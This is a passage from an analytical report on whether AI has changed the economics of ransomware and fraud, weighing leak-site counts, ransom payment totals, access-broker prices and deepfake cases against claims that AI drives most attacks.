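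A gang can also sell stolen data on a market such as Leak Bazaar, where it can earn money from victims who refuse to pay. AI makes the data easier to sell by sorting it, since a buyer who wants contracts or medical records has little use for a million unsorted files. This would be new revenue, because it does not depend on the share of victims who pay a ransom.

Selling stolen data could also reduce ransom income. A victim who pays to prevent a leak is buying a promise that the gang will delete the files. If gangs routinely sell stolen data, that promise is worth less and fewer victims will pay for it. The data is also easy to copy, and more sellers would push prices down. Leak Bazaar shows that some criminals expect to find buyers, but it would have to earn a great deal to make up for even a small fall in large ransoms.

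### Is deepfake fraud a new market?

The best-known deepfake fraud hit the engineering firm Arup in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message that seemed to come from the company's finance chief in Britain, asking for secret payments. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. The criminals used AI to generate the faces and voices, but planned the deception and arranged the receiving bank accounts themselves.

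Criminals stole larger sums this way before deepfakes existed. In 2015 the network equipment maker Ubiquiti lost $46.7 million to criminals who impersonated executives and others by email, and such payment fraud has long been among the costliest crimes in the FBI's loss totals. The Arup thieves used the same story about a senior executive and an urgent secret payment. Deepfakes also got them past the check that should have stopped them, since companies advise staff who doubt an email to speak to the person. Used this way, deepfakes make an old fraud more convincing, which can still raise criminals' income if it works on people who would have refused an email.

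Banks' reports support the case that AI opens newer capabilities. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned that banks' reports of suspected deepfakes had risen since 2023. Criminals were often altering or generating identity documents and photographs to get past the checks for opening an account. They could then use the accounts to receive and move the proceeds of other frauds.

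Forged documents aren't new either, but each one used to take skill and time. If anyone can produce a convincing fake identity in minutes, working accounts become cheap to supply, which helps every fraudster who needs somewhere to send stolen money. This looks more like a new market than the Arup case does, because criminals can sell the accounts or the fake identities to one another. FinCEN warned about the methods but did not estimate how much of the fraud would have failed without AI.

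### A forecast for 2027

Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, told a conference in Dublin in November 2026 that AI would revolutionise ransomware in 2027 (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following "Stagnant" Few Years*). He expects AI to find ways into networks so easily that access brokers will lose much of their market and turn to selling deeper control of networks that gangs have already entered. He also expects attacks to become faster and more profitable, and gangs to sell more stolen data alongside their extortion. He predicts that new groups will form and that the largest will take over smaller ones.

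Cheaper access matters more than Lyne and MacColl allow if labour also becomes cheap. In the invented example with $1,000 of labour, free access cuts the break-even ransom from $12,000 to $5,000, which makes many more small victims profitable to attack.

Higher profits are harder to predict. If breaking in becomes easy for everyone, more gangs will compete for the same victims, and a company that has just paid one gang will have little money left to pay another. McArdle also says that AI has so far mostly made ransomware faster and more efficient without changing the basic process. The forecast therefore predicts a change that the evidence does not yet show, and it comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

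A handful of cases can't show that most gangs work this way. Security companies choose unusual attacks to publicise, and the 3AM attack was the first of its kind that Bitdefender had investigated, which suggests such attacks were still rare in the autumn of 2026. But investigators can miss a gang's use of AI. Bitdefender recognised the model's work from the commands and retries it left in the victim's network. A gang that uses AI only on its own computers, to read stolen files or draft messages, leaves no such traces.

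## What records of attacks, payments and prices show

Only totals can show whether AI has changed the economics of cybercrime, because a single case shows at most that attackers used AI. Security companies publish figures on attacks, payments and prices, but they count differently, and most sell protection against the crimes they count.

### How many attacks there are

Ransomware is usually measured by the leak-site count, the number of victims that gangs name on their own websites. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) put this count at 6,256 for the first half of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier. Two other companies' counts rose much less. Adding up the quarterly counts in GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) and, for early 2025, Security Point Break's *Ransomware Victims Climb in Q1 as Threat Landscape Shifts* (2026) gives a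 rise of 21%. Doing the same with Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* (2025) and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) gives a rise of 9%.

| Who counted | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | about 4,300 | 6,256 | 45% |
| GuidePoint Security | 3,654 | 4,414 | 21% |
| Check Point Research | 3,892 | 4,261 | 9% |

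The companies disagree even about a single gang. They counted 901, 659 and 617 victims of Qilin, the most active gang, in the same six months. Flashpoint also gives a second overall total, 5,410, elsewhere in its report, and lists a 32% rise beside the first total.

Some of the victims counted in these totals were invented. Flashpoint's total includes 550 named by a new gang called 0APT, and without them its rise shrinks to about 32%. GuidePoint Security's analysts judged in *GRITREP* (2026) that 0APT had almost certainly made up its early claims. Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026) reports that a rival gang then broke into 0APT's servers and published files confirming that more than 190 victims were made up. A large campaign can distort the comparison in the other direction. The Cl0p gang named about 390 victims in a single burst in early 2025, which made the next year's increase look smaller.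 Excluding Cl0p's first-quarter victims from both years doubles Check Point Research's rise to 18%.

Gangs mostly name victims who refuse to pay, so their lists of victims can grow just because fewer victims pay, as a speaker pointed out in SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?*. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that about 26.5% of clients at Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, paid in the first half of 2025 and 21% a year later. If gangs name everyone who refuses and nobody who pays, that change alone raises the number of named victims by about 7%. After this correction and the two above, the rises come to about 23%, 12% and 10%. Attacks probably did increase, but by much less than Flashpoint's headline figure.

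The count then reached a record in the third quarter. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported 2,627 claimed attacks, while *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) put the number at almost 3,000. Most of that quarter had passed by September, when, according to the NCSC, AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

### Whether more attacks bring more money

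Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, adds up the payments that reach wallets it has linked to ransomware gangs. It first estimated the 2023 total at $1.1 billion (ASIS International, *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*) and later raised that to $1.25 billion. Its 2026 report, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, gives $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025.

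Chainalysis's newest total starts too low because the company keeps identifying more of the gangs' wallets. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which it later raised. A similar revision would lift the 2025 total to about $900 million, so gangs' income was probably flat that year. The number of victims they named rose by 50%, so income per named victim fell by about a third.

There is no comparable total for 2026. The figures Flashpoint gives for the first half of 2026 (a total of $820 million, down 8%, and a payment rate of 28%) are the same ones Chainalysis had published for the whole of 2025.

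The best evidence on income in 2026 comes from GuidePoint Security, which studied payments to two gangs using data from TRM Labs, another tracing company. Qilin named 659 victims in the first half of 2026, up from 326 a year earlier, but the number of payments traced to it fell from 65 to 43, and their total value fell from $26.8 million to $19.9 million. Its traced income per named victim therefore fell from about $82,000 to about $30,000. GuidePoint suggests that Qilin may have lost experienced affiliates to other gangs, leaving it with people who can't do enough damage to force a payment. This fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast, which implied that break-ins would rise more than successful attacks.

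The Akira gang's income fell from more than $42 million to $8.7 million. In 2025 it had broken into hundreds of networks with passwords stolen through one flaw in SonicWall's network devices, and in 2026 it had no comparable way in. This is evidence against Lyne and MacColl's claim that access doesn't limit criminals' income. An AI model that kept finding such flaws could therefore be worth a lot to a gang that knows how to use them.

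Coveware's records show that the share of victims who pay has fallen, while the typical payment has gone up and down without a trend. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* report the more recent payments.

| Quarter | Share of clients who paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 29% | $200,000 |
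| Q4 2024 | 25% | $111,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 26% | about $400,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $140,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | about $300,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $150,000 |

Other sources give different payment rates. Chainalysis's rate fell from 63.8% in 2024 to about 28% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, a much steeper fall than in Coveware's data. Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims whose files were locked had paid, close to the average of the past four years. Sophos and Coveware could both be right, because Coveware also counts victims who only had data stolen, and just 15% of those paid in the second quarter of 2026. The share of Coveware's cases that involved locked files or other disruption fell from 58% to 42% in one quarter. Part of the fall in its payment rate may therefore come from gangs switching to extortion over stolen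 data alone, which victims pay less often.

The 15% figure also suggests that few gangs are yet using AI effectively to find more valuable secrets in stolen files. If many were, victims of data theft should be paying more often, but Coveware's clients are paying less often than ever. A few pay a great deal, however, and the average payment rose 176% in the same quarter to $1.88 million, largely because a gang called Silent Ransom threatened to publish law firms' confidential records. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) predicted that the campaign would affect most of the 100 largest US law firms before it ended. The large payments support Carlini and colleagues' argument that the right files can be worth millions, but Silent Ransom got the files with human labour. Its members phoned staff while posing as IT support, and some walked into law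 offices. AI could make research on each lawyer and persuasive phone calls cheaper.

It's unclear whether victims are getting smaller. The median Coveware client had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, up from 500 in the first, but very small firms seldom hire a specialist to negotiate. Corsin Camichel, who founded the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs were attacking more small and medium-sized firms on the assumption that they pay faster. The median payment Chainalysis recorded rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, though you would expect it to fall if gangs were settling for ever smaller ransoms. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) described a market that had split between cheap attacks on mid-sized firms and expensive, targeted attacks on large ones, a split that a single median can't show.

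### Why access became cheaper

Flashpoint reports that the average price of initial access fell from $1,427 to $439 and says that AI agents caused the fall by flooding the market with automated tools. Chainalysis gives the same two prices, attributes them to the security company Darkweb IQ, and dates them to the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, so the 69% fall took three years. SANS gives an average of about $671 for 2025, so roughly three-quarters of the fall had happened by then, before the agents that Flashpoint says it observed in 2026.

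Darkweb IQ lists AI-assisted tools as one of several causes. Another is infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords from infected computers. Their operators sell these passwords in bulk, and this business grew large without AI. Infostealers and AI would both increase supply, so the price alone isn't enough to tell their effects apart.

The access on sale may also have got worse. Darkweb IQ describes a glut of cheap access that buyers can do little with, while full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium. If brokers add thousands of weak passwords to the market, the average price falls even if no buyer pays less for the same thing. Weaker demand is a third possibility, since a gang whose victims seldom pay can't afford to spend as much on access.

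If demand for access had weakened, brokers' total income should have dropped along with the price. Chainalysis found that it stayed flat in 2025, at about $14 million or more, which suggests that brokers sold more items at lower prices. There were about twice as many private offers in January 2025 as a year earlier. Offers peaked at 1,127 in June, then fell to 675 in January 2026, only 4% more than in January 2025. This pattern doesn't fit well with a sudden surge in access obtained using AI. Researchers could settle whether quality fell by tracking prices for one fixed kind of access, such as administrator rights at a firm of a given size. To isolate the effect of AI, they would also need to know how sellers had broken in.

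Whatever the cause, cheaper access matters most to crews whose labour is already cheap. In the invented example, paying $439 for access instead of $1,400 lowers the break-even ransom from $12,000 to about $7,200 when labour costs $1,000, but only from $57,000 to about $52,000 when labour costs $10,000. For the ransomware business as a whole the saving is tiny, because known payments to access brokers are less than 2% of known ransoms.

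### What a steady share of exploited flaws means

More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before. Because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws doubled too, from under 700 to about 1,400. If attackers had only been able to handle as many flaws as in 2025, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%.

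So attackers seem to have kept pace with the surge, as they would if AI also helped them write exploits. Defenders may also have got better at noticing exploitation. Twice as many exploited flaws need not mean twice as many victims, because one flaw in popular software can expose a thousand organisations and another only a handful. In Coveware's cases, software flaws became a less common way in during the second quarter of 2026, and phishing and other deception became the most common.

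Attackers also leave most of the available exploits unused. Millares (2026), in *Flashpoint*, reports that 4,015 of the 21,667 flaws Flashpoint recorded in the first half of 2026, or 19%, had public or working exploit code. Flashpoint and VulnCheck count differently, but the gap between 19% and VulnCheck's 1.4% is large. It suggests that criminals are limited less by a shortage of exploits than by a lack of good reasons to use another one, which supports Lyne and MacColl.

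### Losses to fraud

Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to about $21 billion in 2025. Ransomware and data breaches together accounted for only 7,574 of about a million complaints, according to GuidePoint Security.

The FBI also counted about 22,000 complaints linked to AI in 2025, with losses of about $890 million. That is 4% of all reported losses, but more than the $820 million in ransoms that Chainalysis has traced worldwide for the same year. A small effect of AI on fraud could therefore change criminals' income more than a large effect on ransomware.

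However, the count can be too low or too high, because most victims can't tell whether a model wrote the messages that deceived them, and some may blame AI for an ordinary scam. The FBI also doesn't estimate how many of these frauds would have succeeded without AI. Even if all $890 million were new in 2025, it would account for only about a fifth of the year's increase.

### Why AI's share is hard to measure

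Leak-site counts don't show how a gang worked, and AI often leaves few traces, so investigators have to infer its use. FulcrumSec explained a complicated database more quickly and precisely than its known level of skill would allow, so GuidePoint Security concluded that the gang had used a language model. That is a reasonable inference, but an expert could have written the same explanation. AI also hides who the attackers are by removing the clumsy English that used to hint at where a gang came from.

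The number of active ransomware gangs doesn't show whether AI is letting new people in. *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the number rose from 71 to 93 in one quarter of 2026, while the ten largest gangs' share of victims fell from 71% to 57.6%. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that their share dropped below half in the third quarter. AI could be bringing in newcomers, but a new gang may also contain nobody new, because affiliates often carry on under another name when police break up a gang or its members fall out.

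The Gentlemen grew from nothing to one of the largest gangs in under a year, for a mix of reasons. According to its leaked chats, the administrator used AI coding assistants to build the gang's management software in about three days. But Check Point Research traces the gang to an experienced former Qilin affiliate who left over an unpaid commission of about $48,000, and reports that it held about 14,700 already compromised network devices. AI saved the gang some programming, but the stock of devices probably explains far more of its growth. A statistic on "AI-driven attacks" has to count either all of the gang's victims or none of them, so it can't separate AI's contribution from the other causes.

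*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper from MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security, linked about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to AI. Its basic mistake was to count all of a gang's attacks as AI-linked if there was any sign that the gang used AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper described almost every major gang as using AI without giving evidence. Beaumont, who tracked many of these gangs, said the claim was untrue. The paper also listed Emotet, malware that predates current language models and that Beaumont described as long defunct. Marcus Hutchins, who helped to stop the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, ridiculed the paper's methods. Critics noted that Safe Security sells AI-based products and had ties to one of the MIT authors. MIT took the paper down in late 2025.

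A different mistake produced a similar figure in October 2026. The security company Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals, and 84% of the ransomware victims reported that attackers had used AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives the result correctly in its first sentence, but its headline changes 84% of victims to 84% of attacks. The two shares can differ when victims suffer more than one attack. Suppose each victim was attacked four times and AI played a part in 37% of attacks at random. Then 84% of victims would have faced an attack involving AI at least once, although most attacks did not involve it. The survey also relies on what victims believe, and few of them can see how an attacker wrote a message or a program.

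Estimates of total damage are too rough to show AI's effect. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates and built its own from victim surveys and security spending. It puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if AI raised the total by a fifth, or about $100 billion a year, the increase would be too small to detect given that uncertainty.

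GovAI suggests watching for narrower signs instead, such as AI-written code in malware samples, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in hiring by fraud operations. The study of underground forums already examines such discussions. Hiring could be especially informative because large scam operations employ many people just to chat with victims. If they cut those jobs while stealing as much as before, AI has probably made their work cheaper. If they keep the staff and steal more from each victim, AI may be helping them deceive people who would not have fallen for a human.
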